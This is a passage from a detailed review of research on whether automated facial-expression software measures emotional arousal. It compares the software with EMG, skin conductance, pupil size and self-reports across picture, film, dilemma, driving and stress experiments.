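Höfling and colleagues attribute the result to the greater "muscular complexity" of unpleasant expressions. A smile mainly raises the lip corners and cheeks, and sometimes parts the lips. Disgust or distress can lower the brows, narrow the eyes, wrinkle the nose, raise the upper lip and push up the chin. FaceReader 7 averaged the five action units that had risen most above their recent level, so for an expression with only three movements, two of the five values were close to zero. If every movement has an intensity of 0.10, the smile scores (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.06, while the unpleasant expression scores 0.10. The unpleasant expression would therefore score two-thirds higher for arousal even if both people felt equally aroused.

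The choice of pleasant pictures probably widened the gap. The smiling response was strongest for animals and babies, whereas skin conductance rose for erotic scenes, attacks and mutilated bodies. A person being filmed in a laboratory may feel aroused by an erotic photograph without smiling, yet smile calmly at a puppy, in which case a score based on visible movement would rank the puppy as more arousing.

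FaceReader's valence score did not distinguish unpleasant pictures from neutral ones, yet its arousal score was highest for the unpleasant ones. The valence score falls only when an expression resembles one of the negative emotions that the software learned from example photographs, such as anger or disgust. A wince that resembles none of these can leave valence unchanged, but its movements still count towards arousal. Höfling and colleagues also suggest that people may turn their heads slightly away from unpleasant pictures. This could change the estimates of several action units at once and raise the arousal score without any change of expression.

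The muscular explanation is plausible but untested. Höfling and colleagues did not report which action units produced the arousal scores. A researcher with the original video could test it by counting how many of the five places were filled for each kind of picture.

### What 43 viewers reveal about one viewer

All these correlations describe pictures and not people, so a weak relationship in the averages can correspond to almost none in a single viewer.

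Suppose that 4% of the variation in one viewer's facial scores follows a pattern that all viewers share. The average of 43 viewers' scores then has a reliability of .64, by the formula for averaging raters. If the shared pattern correlates with the group's ratings of felt arousal at .34, the averages correlate with those ratings at .34 × √.64 = .27, as in the experiment. One viewer's scores correlate with the group's ratings at only .34 × √.04 = .07. That viewer's scores might correlate more strongly with their own ratings, but the published correlations cannot show whether they do.

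The facial score also varied widely between students. In the fourth second, it rose by an average of 2.81 for unpleasant pictures, with a standard deviation of 4.64 between people. If these values follow a bell curve, about 27% of the students showed no rise, even after averaging over 24 unpleasant pictures. For a single picture, the share would probably be higher. Other researchers cannot easily calculate the missing correlations within each person, because Höfling and colleagues deposited only aggregated data, which are available on request.

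Skin conductance has the same weakness. In *Intraindividual Variability Matters*, Koppold, Lonsdorf and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 483 people's responses to pictures. They first sorted each person's trials by felt arousal and averaged the skin responses across people. The averages supported the traditional view that equally arousing pictures produce similar responses, with a rank correlation of .55 between the data and a model of that view.

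They then reversed the order, comparing the trials within each person before averaging. The new pattern barely correlated with the first (.08) and represented individual people better. It also fitted better with a model in which calm pictures produce similar skin responses and arousing ones produce varied responses. So even if a facial score matched skin conductance perfectly in group averages, a single strong skin response would remain an uncertain sign of how aroused a person felt.

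### Muscle activity that the camera misses

Facial EMG shows whether the muscles were active, so it can be used to test the software without relying on a definition of arousal. Software does well on this test when people make strong expressions on purpose. Kulke, Feyerabend and Schacht (2020), in *A Comparison of the Affectiva iMotions Facial Expression Analysis Software With EMG*, asked 20 students to imitate photographs of happy, angry and neutral faces, once with electrodes and once without. For each method, the researchers calculated a balance between smiling and frowning, from −1 to +1. The AFFDEX balance correlated with the EMG balance at .76 when it was based on scores for the two movements, and at .79 when it was based on scores for joy and anger.

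These correlations are high partly because the researchers pooled 60 values, one for each student in each of the three conditions. The averages for the three conditions alone would correlate at .99, since both methods put happy faces near the top and angry ones near the bottom. The result shows that AFFDEX can distinguish a deliberate smile from a deliberate frown, but not that it gives a slightly stronger smile a slightly higher score, which a continuous measure must do.

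People move their faces much less when they are only watching a picture or another face. In *Measuring facial mimicry*, Westermann, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) showed 33 people short videos of faces that became happy or angry over two seconds, and told them to empathise but not to imitate. The viewers' muscle activity, measured by EMG, still began to rise about 400 milliseconds after the video started, for both happy and angry faces.

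AFFDEX detected the smiles about 800 milliseconds later than the EMG did. Its lip-corner score then correlated with the smiling muscle's activity at up to .54 across viewers. The frowning muscle became more active during the angry videos, but AFFDEX's anger score stayed at zero and its brow-lowering score never correlated significantly with the muscle's activity.

Höfling and colleagues found a similar difference with FaceReader. Its valence score separated pleasant from neutral pictures about as well as EMG did (effect sizes of 0.54 and 0.56). For unpleasant versus neutral pictures, the effect size was only 0.14 with FaceReader, compared with 0.56 with EMG. The two methods correlated at .80 across the pleasant pictures but at a non-significant .18 across the unpleasant ones.

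Electrodes above the brow may have hidden some frowns from the camera in both experiments. Westermann and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by painting over the electrodes in every frame, because AFFDEX had misidentified them as parts of the eyebrows. The results of Shepelenko and colleagues suggest that electrodes do interfere with the scoring. FaceReader's anger scores for people without electrodes correlated across pictures with the electrical activity of the frowning muscle (.63), but its scores for the people who wore electrodes did not. The software can therefore detect spontaneous frowns, at least when researchers average over about 45 faces without electrodes.

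Hsu and Sato tested three programs on single reactions. Their participants watched live or recorded smiles and frowns, in about 3,000 trials in total. For each trial, the researchers calculated how much activity in the smiling muscle and each program's estimate of AU 12 changed.

| Program | Trials in which AU 12 changed in the same direction as the muscle | Within-person correlation with the muscle |
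|---|---|---|
| FaceReader 9 | 56% | .51 |
| Py-Feat 0.6 | 55% | .34 |
| OpenFace 2.2, without the trials it scored as zero throughout | 56% | .52 |

Guessing would give the right direction in about half of the trials, so 56% is a poor result. The correlation of .51 looks much better, because it would imply agreement on direction in about 67% of trials if the changes followed a bell curve. The most likely reason for the gap is that a few clearly visible smiles produced most of the correlation, while the software's estimates in the remaining trials were close to random. FaceReader's average increase in AU 12 during live smiles supports this explanation. It was 0.0027 on a scale from 0 to 1, far below the 0.1 at which Noldus starts to grade a movement as a trace.

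The programs still detected differences between conditions when Hsu and Sato averaged over many trials. All three confirmed the EMG finding that people smile back more at a live person than at a recording. EMG and Py-Feat also detected a smaller effect, the difference between responses to recorded smiles and recorded frowns, which FaceReader and OpenFace narrowly missed.

Agreement was poorest within single trials. Hsu and Sato compared AU 12 with muscle activity second by second, allowing for the delay between them. During live smiles, the correlation peaked at an average of .09 for FaceReader and .14 for OpenFace. These trials lasted three seconds and contained little visible movement, so longer and stronger reactions should give higher correlations. Still, AU 12 is one of the easiest movements for software to detect, and an arousal score has to combine it with harder ones.

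Averaging over many pictures reduces random error, but it cannot recover movements below a detection threshold. Suppose a program reports zero for every movement weaker than 0.05. A viewer whose brows contract by 0.03 at each of 100 unpleasant pictures will have an average of zero. Hsu and Sato warn that researchers who study groups with weak expressions, as in research on autism and schizophrenia, could wrongly conclude that these people do not react at all.

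The threshold may also explain part of the software's delay. In the experiment by Höfling and colleagues, EMG distinguished the kinds of picture in the first second, but FaceReader's valence and arousal scores did not until the third. Hsu and Sato measured a delay of only a fraction of a second. Electrodes could detect a slowly growing movement at once, a second or two before it became visible to the camera. Smoothing may add to the delay, because in the experiment by Westermann and colleagues the lip-corner score started later than the muscle activity and also peaked a full second later.

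Some muscle activity is invisible on camera, however strong it is. *emg2face* (2026), a paper on animating faces from dense grids of electrodes, gives the example of clenched teeth, a familiar sign of effort, stress or suppressed anger. Once the teeth meet, the jaw muscles can tense without moving the jaw. Electrodes can record this tension, but a camera has almost nothing to detect. Even better analysis of facial movement would therefore not give a high score to a tense, silent viewer with a clenched jaw.

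### Newer software and stronger reactions

These results may partly reflect old software and mild pictures. Hsu and Sato summarise an earlier experiment in which FaceReader 7 detected no imitation during passive viewing, whereas version 9 detected smiles in their own experiment. They also report that a newer model for action units greatly improved Py-Feat's results on the same videos. Kulke and colleagues' study of deliberate expressions shows that software performs much better when the face moves strongly.

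The 2026 experiment with dog pictures by Shepelenko and colleagues is the closest to a recent replication that includes arousal. FaceReader 8's arousal score did not correlate significantly with felt arousal, with or without electrodes on the face. Poor video cannot fully explain this, because the valence score from the recordings without electrodes agreed closely with felt valence.

In the group without electrodes, FaceReader's valence score predicted participants' average donation to help the dogs for each picture well (−.83), with larger donations for pictures that produced more negative expressions. Its arousal score did not correlate significantly with donations in either group. Felt arousal correlated with donations only in the group with electrodes (.48), so it was not a dependable predictor either.

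This experiment doesn't rule out the weak relationship that Höfling and colleagues found. If the true correlation between the facial score and felt arousal is .27, a test with 32 pictures would detect it only about a third of the time. Pictures of dogs may also produce a narrower range of arousal than pictures of erotic scenes and mutilated bodies, which would lower the correlation. Neither experiment is evidence of a strong relationship, and both are compatible with a small positive one or none.

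Better detection of facial movement would not necessarily make the score a better measure of arousal, because the formula matters more here than the camera or the network that recognises action units. Under the version 7 rule, software that registered every faint frown would give unpleasant pictures even higher scores, which could make arousal harder to distinguish from unpleasantness.

FaceReader 10 may do better for that reason. Its arousal rule averages the three highest values, and a smile with three movements can supply all three. Ignoring closed eyes (AU 43), the smile and the unpleasant expression in the example above would both score 0.10. With real faces, some of the difference would probably remain, because the three strongest of five varying movements tend to be stronger than three movements taken alone. The Höfling and Shepelenko studies used older versions, so we can't tell from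 their results how much the new rule helps.

Stronger pictures would produce more visible facial movement, but a fair test would also need to hold valence constant, for example by comparing a picture of a polluted river with a picture of an attack that people rate as equally unpleasant but more arousing. The test would also leave the face uncovered and calculate the correlation separately for each viewer.

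## Film and problem-solving experiments: agreement from moment to moment

Films and problem-solving tasks hold people's attention for minutes, so researchers can correlate a person's facial expressions with another signal over time. The agreement that software could reach depends on how closely facial expressions and bodily responses change together, which researchers have studied using trained coders and facial electrodes.

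### How closely feeling, face and body move together

Psychologists call this agreement coherence, and they disagree about how much of it to expect. Some think that an emotion such as fear drives the feeling, the expression and the racing heart together, while others think that these responses arise separately and only sometimes coincide. In *Coherence of emotional response systems*, Mauss, Zerwas and colleagues (2024) reviewed nine studies that tested for coherence with what they consider the best methods. Each study had between 56 and 186 participants, who turned a dial to report their feelings from second to second, usually during films. Most of the studies that measured expression used either facial EMG or coders who rated participants' behaviour with a similar dial.

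In the American studies, feeling and behaviour had an average correlation of .49 (five studies, from .13 to .74), and feeling and physiology had an average correlation of .28 (seven studies, from .09 to .43). Mauss and colleagues found too few studies to summarise the correlation between behaviour and physiology, which matters most for a facial arousal score. If the face and the body were related only through what the person feels, they would correlate at roughly .49 × .28 = .14. The true figure could be higher, for example if a sudden noise triggers both responses before the person feels anything. Still, a low correlation between a facial score and skin conductance would be unsurprising even with perfect software.

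Individuals also differ widely around these averages. In a 2023 study by Zerwas and colleagues, which the review includes, 160 women watched a film with two amusing scenes and a sad one between them. Their reported valence correlated with the coders' ratings at .49 on average, but individual correlations ranged from −.72 to .92. For skin conductance, the average was .41 and the range was −.82 to .95. When the same women gave a stressful speech, the averages dropped to .17 for the coders' ratings and −.01 for skin conductance. Coherence during a film is therefore a poor guide to coherence in a task where people talk and manage the impression they make.

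Part of the published coherence comes from how researchers calculate it. All nine studies searched for the delay at which two signals agreed best, usually up to ten seconds in either direction. Some then kept the sign of the strongest correlation, while others ignored it and counted −.60 as .60. Saito and colleagues used both methods in 2023 on the same recordings of 56 Japanese adults. The table shows how felt arousal correlated with skin conductance.

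| Film | Sign kept | Sign ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | −.07 | .62 |
| Sadness | −.08 | .58 |
| Neutral | .14 | .60 |
| Contentment | .20 | .51 |
| Amusement | .00 | .44 |

In the second column, the neutral film scores as high as the emotional ones, so the high values there don't show coherence. Searching for the best delay finds strong correlations by chance, and ignoring the sign makes them all positive. When the sign is kept, these chance correlations largely cancel out, and little correlation remains. Mauss and colleagues also made all results positive before averaging them, so their .28 for feeling and physiology is probably too high.

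Mauss, Levenson and colleagues (2005), in *The tie that binds?*, examined how feeling, facial behaviour and physiology move together within individuals. According to the later review, studies of this kind tend to find that skin conductance rises with amusement but stays level or falls with sadness. In the 2005 experiment, this pattern remained after accounting for body movement, so it isn't just a result of people shaking with laughter. A facial score based on the amount of movement could therefore correlate positively with skin conductance in a funny scene and negatively in a sad one, and the two could cancel out over a whole film.

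People who felt more intense amusement in that experiment also showed closer agreement between their amused behaviour and their physiology. The same was true of sadness, though less strongly. But three other studies in the review found no effect of intensity on coherence, so films that provoke stronger emotions may not produce closer agreement.

In eight of the nine studies, participants reported valence or a specific emotion, not arousal. Rattel and colleagues' 2020 study of 44 Austrian students gives a better indication for felt arousal, although the review gives it less weight because its method was less thorough. During 15 film clips, felt arousal correlated at .57 with skin conductance responses, but at only .20 with activity in the frowning muscle and .14 with activity in the smiling muscle. This fits the picture-viewing experiments, where activity in the same two muscles mainly followed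 valence. Software has the advantage of measuring many more facial movements.

### Predicting felt arousal from action units

Zhang, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Sensing emotional valence and arousal dynamics through automated facial action unit analysis*, tested whether those extra movements help. They filmed 23 Japanese adults, average age 22, as each watched five films alone. The films lasted two and a half to three and a half minutes and were meant to produce anger, sadness, no particular emotion, contentment and amusement. The researchers used FaceReader 9 to measure the 20 action units that its arousal score uses, but they did not test the score itself.

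After watching all the films once, participants watched them again while moving a slider to show how pleasant they had felt at each moment of the first viewing, and then a third time to show how aroused they had felt. Rating from memory kept the task from disturbing their natural reactions, and earlier studies found that such ratings agree closely with live ones. But the arousal ratings always came last, when participants had already seen each joke twice and were furthest from their original reaction. This could be one reason the software predicted arousal less well than valence.

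Zhang and colleagues averaged the data over ten-second sections. They trained a model on 22 people, tested it on the remaining person, and repeated this until every person had served as the test. With a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can learn complicated relationships, predicted and actual ratings correlated at .29 on average for arousal and .42 for valence. An ordinary linear model did about as well, with correlations of .28 and .43.

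A correlation of .29 accounts for about 8% of the variation in a person's arousal ratings, but the result is still useful because the model was not trained on data from the person it was tested on. The standard error of .06 implies that individual correlations had a standard deviation of about .29. If they followed a bell curve, the correlation was negative for about one person in six.

It is less clear that the model followed arousal from moment to moment, because Zhang and colleagues joined the five films together before calculating each correlation. Average arousal ratings were 6.5 for the amusing film, 6.4 for the angry one, 6.3 for the sad one, 4.4 for the contented one and 3.8 for the neutral one. If a model could only recognise laughter, and predicted high arousal throughout the amusing film and low arousal in the others, its predictions would correlate at about .49 with these averages.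 If differences between films made up just over a third of the variation in a person's ratings, this model would reach .29 overall without detecting any change within a film.

Zhang and colleagues found that most links between single action units and ratings remained after allowing for each film's valence. But they grouped the films as negative, neutral or positive, which put the amusing film with the calm film about wild birds. Smiling could still differ between those two films without tracking arousal within either. Calculating correlations separately for each film would settle the question, and the existing data would be enough to do so.

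### The movements that mattered

In the random forest, the most important action units for predicting felt arousal were closed eyes (AU 43), a wrinkled nose (AU 9), raised cheeks (AU 6) and tightened eyelids (AU 7). When Zhang and colleagues examined each action unit separately, arousal also rose with the outer brow raise (AU 2), the lip-corner pull (AU 12) and the chin raise (AU 17). The article's table marks the upper-lip raise (AU 10) as significant too, though the text leaves it out.

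FaceReader's current rule, which averages the three highest values, treats 19 movements as equal signs of arousal. Twelve of them, including lowered brows, widened eyes, parted lips and a dropped jaw, had no significant relationship with felt arousal in this experiment. The rule can therefore give a high score for movements that were not a reliable sign of how aroused a person felt. Some of these movements may matter in other situations. People would be most likely to widen their eyes and drop their jaws when frightened or startled, and none of the five films was meant to cause those reactions.

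The result for closed eyes supports Noldus's decision to include them in the formula. If open eyes contribute 1 to the score, an average AU 43 of 0.3 lowers the score by 0.1. Under the other reading of the formula, the score leaves out eye closure, the best single predictor here. Since people seldom close their eyes for long during a film, the one-second averages probably reflect blinks and drooping eyelids.

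Nose wrinkling is harder to interpret. It usually suggests disgust, but here it was associated with pleasant feelings as well as high arousal, probably because people wrinkle their noses when they laugh. Its link with arousal was one of the few that disappeared after the researchers controlled for the films' valence, so it may have been a sign of amusement that happened to coincide with an arousing film.

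Zhang and colleagues also measured lowered brows (AU 4) throughout every film, and suspect that a single overhead lamp cast shadows between the participants' eyebrows. A linear model can learn to give AU 4 little weight, but under the three-highest rule it could be one of the three movements counted for the whole recording. Since the linear model did as well as the random forest, a formula for felt arousal could be simple, but it would need to weight movements differently.

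### Facial arousal and pupil size during moral dilemmas

Michel and colleagues compared FaceReader 9's final arousal score with pupil diameter. Their 28 participants read three everyday moral dilemmas, one set in a student work group and two in the workplace, and chose between two courses of action in each. FaceReader calculated arousal five times per second from webcam video while an eye tracker measured the pupil. The researchers kept the lighting and screen background constant, which removes the main problem with using pupil size during films. They filled in the gaps left by blinks, averaged the pupil data to five values per second and calculated a rank correlation between the two measures for each person and dilemma.

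They expected wider pupils when the face looked more aroused, but on average found the opposite.

| | Dilemma 1 | Dilemma 2 | Dilemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical duration | 55 s | 39 s | 42 s |
| Mean correlation between facial score and pupil | −.13 | −.09 | −.11 |
| Lowest and highest individual correlation | −.65, .38 | −.42, .22 | −.53, .25 |
| Correlation when the facial score was in its highest third | −.13 | −.18 | −.16 |
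| Middle third | .08 | .04 | .09 |
| Lowest third | .07 | .04 | .10 |

The durations are surprisingly short. Reading the 317-word second dilemma in 39 seconds would require a speed of about 480 words per minute, roughly twice the normal rate. Many participants may have skimmed the text, or the recordings may cover only part of the task.

Michel and colleagues offer two main explanations for the negative correlations. First, participants may have been regulating their emotions. In earlier research they cite, pupils narrowed when people suppressed a feeling but widened when people reappraised it by trying to see the situation differently. They suggest that individual correlations varied so much because people used different strategies. Second, mental effort may have played a role, since the pupil may respond to emotion mainly when a task demands little thought. Strong emotion may also make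 it harder to concentrate, which would reduce effort and narrow the pupil.

Reappraisal explains the negative correlation better than suppression does, since the effort of reappraising could widen the pupil while the face relaxes. Someone who suppresses an emotion also keeps their face still, so the facial score and pupil size should both fall, producing a positive correlation. Michel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not record which strategy participants used. In the studies Mauss and colleagues reviewed, instructions to suppress emotion usually weakened coherence, though one study found no effect.

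Mental effort is a more convincing explanation. A participant working through the dilemma may stare at the text with a still face and wide pupils, then grimace or smile on reaching a decision, just as the effort ends. If the pupil mainly reflected effort, the experiment did not test whether the facial score follows physiological arousal. The two signals could disagree even if each measured its own target perfectly. Also recording skin conductance would have helped to separate effort from arousal, though effort can affect sweating too.

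### Other possible causes of the negative correlation

The researchers did not calibrate FaceReader to each participant's face, but a constant error in one person's score doesn't change a correlation calculated within that person. The 60-second subtraction in version 9 also removes most constant errors.

That subtraction could have contributed to the result. If a reader starts with a neutral face, frowns as the conflict becomes clear and keeps frowning while weighing the options, the subtraction gradually removes the frown from the arousal score. If the effort of deciding also keeps the pupils wide or widens them further, the score would fall while pupil size stayed high or rose. This is a guess, but anyone with the recordings could test it by recalculating arousal from the action units without the subtraction.

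Eyelid movements are another possible cause. Raised cheeks (AU 6) and tightened eyelids (AU 7) increase the facial score and also narrow the eye opening. If an eyelid covers the edge of the pupil, the eye tracker may record a smaller diameter, as it does just before and after a blink. The effect would be strongest when the face is most active, which is when Michel and colleagues found the negative correlation. Recalculating the score without AU 6, AU 7 and eye closure (AU 43) would show whether these movements are responsible.

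Michel and colleagues report p < .001 for each of the mean correlations, which overstates the evidence if their test treated values a fifth of a second apart as independent. A test using one correlation per person is safer. In a group of 28, a range from −.65 to .38 would be typical of a standard deviation of about .26. The average of −.13 would then have a standard error of about .05, and p would be about .01. The same estimate gives p of about .006 for each of the other two dilemmas. So the average relationship was probably negative, and autocorrelation alone doesn't explain it. A trend shared by most participants could still explain it, for example if pupils gradually narrowed during the task while faces became livelier.

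The differences between individuals are weaker evidence. If one recording is equivalent to between 15 and 40 independent samples, chance alone would give the correlations a standard deviation of .16 to .27. The ranges in the table imply almost the same spread, .16 to .26, so there may be no real individual differences for emotion regulation to explain. A simple check would be to test whether the people with strongly negative correlations in one dilemma also had them in the other two.

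Dividing the scores into thirds adds some information but makes the correlations harder to interpret. If the relationship were a straight line with an overall correlation of −.13, the correlation would shrink to about −.07 within the highest third and −.03 within the middle third, because scores vary less within each third. The correlations in the highest third were stronger than this, so the relationship may differ when the face is most active. But the highest third is high only compared with the rest of the data. Participants' average ratings of guilt, shame, anger and sadness were all below 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, so these were not moments of intense emotion, and the data don't support explanations based on the effects of extreme arousal.

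### The lag of 2.81 "milliseconds"

Michel and colleagues also used Granger tests to test whether changes in the facial score came before changes in the pupil. They report average lags of 2.81, 3.44 and 2.18 milliseconds for the three dilemmas, and say they searched lags of up to 10 milliseconds. These units can't be right. At five values per second, neighbouring values are 200 milliseconds apart, so a delay of three milliseconds can't be detected in these data, and the iris can't react that quickly.

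The numbers are most likely sampling steps. The average lags would then be 2.81 × 0.2 = 0.56 seconds, 0.69 seconds and 0.44 seconds, and the search would have covered two seconds. This is an inference from the sampling rate, not a correction by the researchers. Because FaceReader's estimates trail the muscles slightly, the facial movement and the pupil change might be somewhat more than half a second apart.

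Even after this correction, the lag is a weak basis for the adaptive learning systems that Michel and colleagues have in mind, which would respond to the first sign of a student's emotion. The averages exclude participants without a significant Granger result. The researchers found that changes in the pupil did not significantly predict changes in the face, and they conclude that emotional arousal drives the change in pupil size. But a sentence in the dilemma could also have affected both, the face first and the pupil slightly later.

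### Comparing the face with heart rate, breathing and skin conductance

A larger experiment measured how well different signals predict felt arousal in the same people. In *CAST-Phys*, Comas, Vera and colleagues (2025) recorded 61 people as they watched 18 videos of 30 to 60 seconds each. Sensors measured pulse, breathing and skin conductance, and Py-Feat estimated 20 action units from one video frame per second. After each video, participants rated their valence and arousal. The researchers sorted the arousal ratings into three classes (activated, neutral and deactivated) and trained programs to predict the class. The experiment therefore compares whole reactions to a video and does not test agreement from second to second.

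The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. In the camera columns, the software estimated pulse and breathing from the facial video instead of using the sensors.

| Signal | Arousal, sensors | Arousal, camera | Valence, sensors | Valence, camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial action units | – | 45.0 | – | 42.9 |
| Pulse | 50.1 | 40.7 | 49.6 | 51.1 |
| Breathing | 49.3 | 47.6 | 47.7 | 46.3 |
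| Skin conductance | 41.0 | – | 47.2 | – |
| All available signals, including the face | 52.6 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 51.8 |

The three classes were not equally common, so the right benchmark for accuracy is probably 39.6% rather than the one-third expected from guessing among equally common classes. One of the eight types of program tested was correct for 39.6% of arousal ratings, with an F1 score of 0.225. A program that always chose a class making up 39.6% of the ratings would get the same figures, if the F1 score is weighted by class size. Accuracy was above this benchmark by about five percentage points for the face, ten for the pulse sensor and little more than one for skin conductance.

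Comas and colleagues conclude that physiological signals were more informative than facial expressions. For arousal, this is true of pulse and breathing but not of skin conductance, the usual reference for physiological arousal. Skin conductance predicted felt arousal poorly here, but the two had a correlation of .57 in the Austrian study. One possible reason for the difference is that Comas and colleagues used a single program for everyone, whereas the Austrian researchers calculated correlations within each person. Under the conditions Comas and colleagues used, a facial score that matched skin conductance perfectly would predict felt arousal just as poorly.

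All these percentages may be slightly too high. For each signal, the researchers report the best result from several types of program, which favours lucky results. They also seem to have selected the useful features from the full dataset before testing, so the test data could have influenced the selection. Both problems affect every signal, but a gap of two or three points between signals is still weak evidence of a real difference.

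Comas and colleagues were surprised by the face's low result for valence and asked three people to label the same frames. The annotators were right 45% of the time, close to the software's 42.9%, so the low accuracy came mainly from how little the faces showed about valence. In one example, four participants all reported feeling pleasant and activated at the same video, but only two looked amused, while the other two had neutral faces. Better software could not have told from those frames that the second pair felt the same way. The 45% listed for the face in the table is the software's accuracy for arousal, for which no human comparison exists.

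The action units that predicted arousal also differed from those in the Japanese experiment. Of the four that mattered most in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, only raised cheeks were significantly related to arousal in CAST-Phys, while closed eyes, a wrinkled nose and tightened eyelids were not. The outer brow raise, lip-corner pull and chin raise predicted arousal in both experiments. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the software and the sampling, since one frame per second catches a blink only by chance. The disagreement still suggests that a formula fitted to one set of films and one program may fail with others.

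The software's heart rate estimates from camera video were off by only 1.1 beats per minute on average, but accuracy for arousal fell from 50.1% with the pulse sensor to 40.7% with the camera, hardly better than always choosing the largest class. The programs classifying arousal relied partly on small variations in the time between heartbeats, which are much harder to recover from video than the average rate. The software misplaced beats when some participants covered their faces in disgust or moved their heads quickly.

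The camera's estimate of breathing rate correlated at only .33 with the chest sensor, yet it predicted felt arousal almost as well as the sensor did (47.6% compared with 49.3%). Perhaps the few features that mattered for prediction were still usable despite the errors. Or the estimate may have picked up other head and face movements, which also increase when people react. In that case, part of what the software reports as breathing would be the same visible activity that the action units already measure.

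## Tests under stress and in simulated driving

People who watch films in a laboratory usually sit still and have little at stake, but researchers also hope to measure arousal in people under pressure, such as drivers and job applicants. Two experiments recorded people's faces and skin conductance together in such conditions, and their results seem to conflict. In one, software detected no facial reaction in most people in a simulated self-driving car. In the other, models trained on video predicted felt arousal better than chance during stressful tasks such as a timed test.

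### Uncomfortable rides and neutral faces

Van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, put 32 people in a driving simulator on a moving platform. The car drove itself round a wide bend and halted at a stop sign just past it. It drove either calmly or "dynamically", with less time to spare before it stopped, and in half of the rides a pedestrian crossed in front of it. Each participant experienced all four combinations twice. During the rides, participants turned a knob to rate their comfort from 0 (extremely uncomfortable) to 10 (extremely comfortable), while a webcam filmed their faces and electrodes on two fingers recorded skin conductance.

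Comfort changed significantly during all four kinds of ride. The pedestrian made no significant difference when the car drove calmly, but roughly doubled the drop in comfort when it drove dynamically. The researchers analysed faces only in the dynamic ride with the pedestrian, the worst condition, where a reaction was most likely.

The researchers used a neural network that gives each video frame confidence scores for a neutral face and six emotions. They analysed data from 24 of the 32 participants. They excluded some of the other eight because their comfort ratings were inconsistent, and the rest because the software could not read their faces reliably, for reasons that included glasses, looking down and skin tone.

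The software classified 15 of the 24 participants' faces as neutral throughout both rides. With so few people, the true share could be from about 43% to 79%. Of the other nine, eight showed happiness and four showed surprise, but fear was never the main expression. Over all frames, the network assigned 92% of its confidence to neutral faces, 3.1% to happiness and 0.2% to fear. The happy expressions typically came after the pedestrian had crossed, and van Elburg and colleagues suggest that these expressions showed relief.

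A neutral label can also mean that the software failed. A second network that the researchers tried labelled every face neutral, even very exaggerated expressions recorded to test it. The researchers therefore watched the participants' recordings themselves and found no obvious reaction that the first network had missed. The faces probably did move little, although a person watching a video can overlook movements that facial EMG would record. Faint movements were also hard to see because the only light came from the monitor, the webcam was often above eye level, and large eye-tracking glasses hid part of some faces.

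Facial reactions were also less repeatable than comfort ratings, which were fairly consistent between the two rides. Only one of the nine people who reacted did so as strongly on the second ride. Four of the others showed a weaker version of the same reaction, and four showed nothing similar. A facial score could therefore make passengers seem to have got used to a ride they still found uncomfortable.

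### Was skin conductance better?

Van Elburg and colleagues conclude that skin conductance is a more reliable sign of discomfort than facial expression, but their evidence is weaker than it seems. In one test, a program used the time and height of the largest skin-conductance response to classify rides as calm or dynamic, with 74% accuracy. If the car braked at different moments in the two driving styles, the program could have distinguished them by timing alone, however strongly people reacted.

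In another test, a neural network predicted the comfort rating from the previous five seconds of data. The researchers counted a prediction as correct if it was within one point of the actual rating, or within two points when that rating was near either end of the scale.

| Data used | Correct predictions | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Motion of the car | 62.9% | 1.33 points |
| Skin conductance | 55.5% | 1.66 points |
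| Both | 65.1% | 1.35 points |

Skin conductance added little to predictions based on the car's motion. The motion was identical for everyone who had the same kind of ride, so a model could do well by learning when people usually turn the knob. For people the model had not been trained on, predictions from skin conductance alone correlated positively with comfort in all 14 cases, but predictions from motion were much more accurate.

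The researchers write that people with neutral faces still showed discomfort in their ratings and skin conductance. But the published skin conductance analyses pool the participants, so they don't show how many of the 15 people with neutral faces had a clear bodily reaction. The analyses also exclude the six people whose skin conductance fell below 1 microsiemens, because the researchers suspected loose electrodes. Measuring skin conductance in a moving vehicle also has practical problems.

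### What the driving result implies for arousal

The experiment is only indirect evidence about facial arousal scores. The network sorted faces into emotion categories and did not calculate an arousal score. The knob measured comfort, which differs from arousal because a ride can be unpleasant without being exciting.

Part of the result probably also applies to scores based on action units. These scores have little to measure in a face that barely moves, so FaceReader's arousal score and AFFDEX engagement would probably have stayed low for most of the 15 people. But an action-unit score could register slightly raised brows or pressed lips in a "neutral" face. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest action units as a more sensitive alternative.

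For the people who smiled, a score based on facial movement would have peaked just after the danger had passed, when comfort was already recovering. Skin conductance lags behind events, so it could have risen together with this score even if fright caused the sweating and relief caused the smile.

Earlier driving studies, summarised by van Elburg and colleagues, also found mostly neutral faces or no fear. In a 2016 simulator experiment by Wintersberger and colleagues, software classified 94.3% of about 31,000 images of passengers as neutral, 4.4% as happy and none as fearful. Facial expressions still differed significantly depending on whether passengers believed a man, a woman or a computer was driving, while heart rate variability did not. In a 2020 study, Sini and colleagues showed driving videos to eight people, and the software detected sadness most often and never detected fear.

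A 2020 project by Beggiato and colleagues found different results for the bodily signals. People's pupils widened and they blinked less in uncomfortable situations, such as coming close to the vehicle ahead, but the skin conductance results were inconclusive and depended on where the electrodes were placed. Beggiato and colleagues also briefly reported signs of surprise and tension in the face. These studies support the finding that passengers seldom look afraid, but they do not establish that skin conductance is generally a better measure than facial expression.

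### Predicting felt arousal during stressful tasks

In *Detection of arousal and valence from facial expressions and physiological responses*, Bruin, Stuldreher and colleagues (2024) exposed 51 people to several kinds of stress and analysed data from 49 of them. One task was a test that most people could not finish in the time allowed. In another, participants learned that they would have to sing after a 60-second countdown, and the researchers took recordings during the countdown. In a third, participants answered a moral dilemma about a colleague's drug use, believing that an expert would review the video.

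Each task had a calm version that was otherwise similar. For example, participants followed simple instructions, such as selecting the second answer, instead of answering test questions. They also watched a relaxing film and a frightening clip with sudden bursts of loud noise. After each of these eight conditions, they rated their arousal and valence from 0 to 10, and the researchers classed ratings above 5 as high.

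OpenFace measured action units, gaze and head position, while electrodes recorded heart activity and skin conductance. Bruin and colleagues summarised each signal over the whole condition, for example by its average and how much it varied, and trained models to predict whether the person's rating was high or low. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for people left out of each round of training. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

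| Data used to train and test the model | Arousal: video and physiology | Arousal: video | Arousal: physiology | Valence: video and physiology | Valence: video | Valence: physiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed test | 81 | 72 | 52 | 78 | 62 | 73 |
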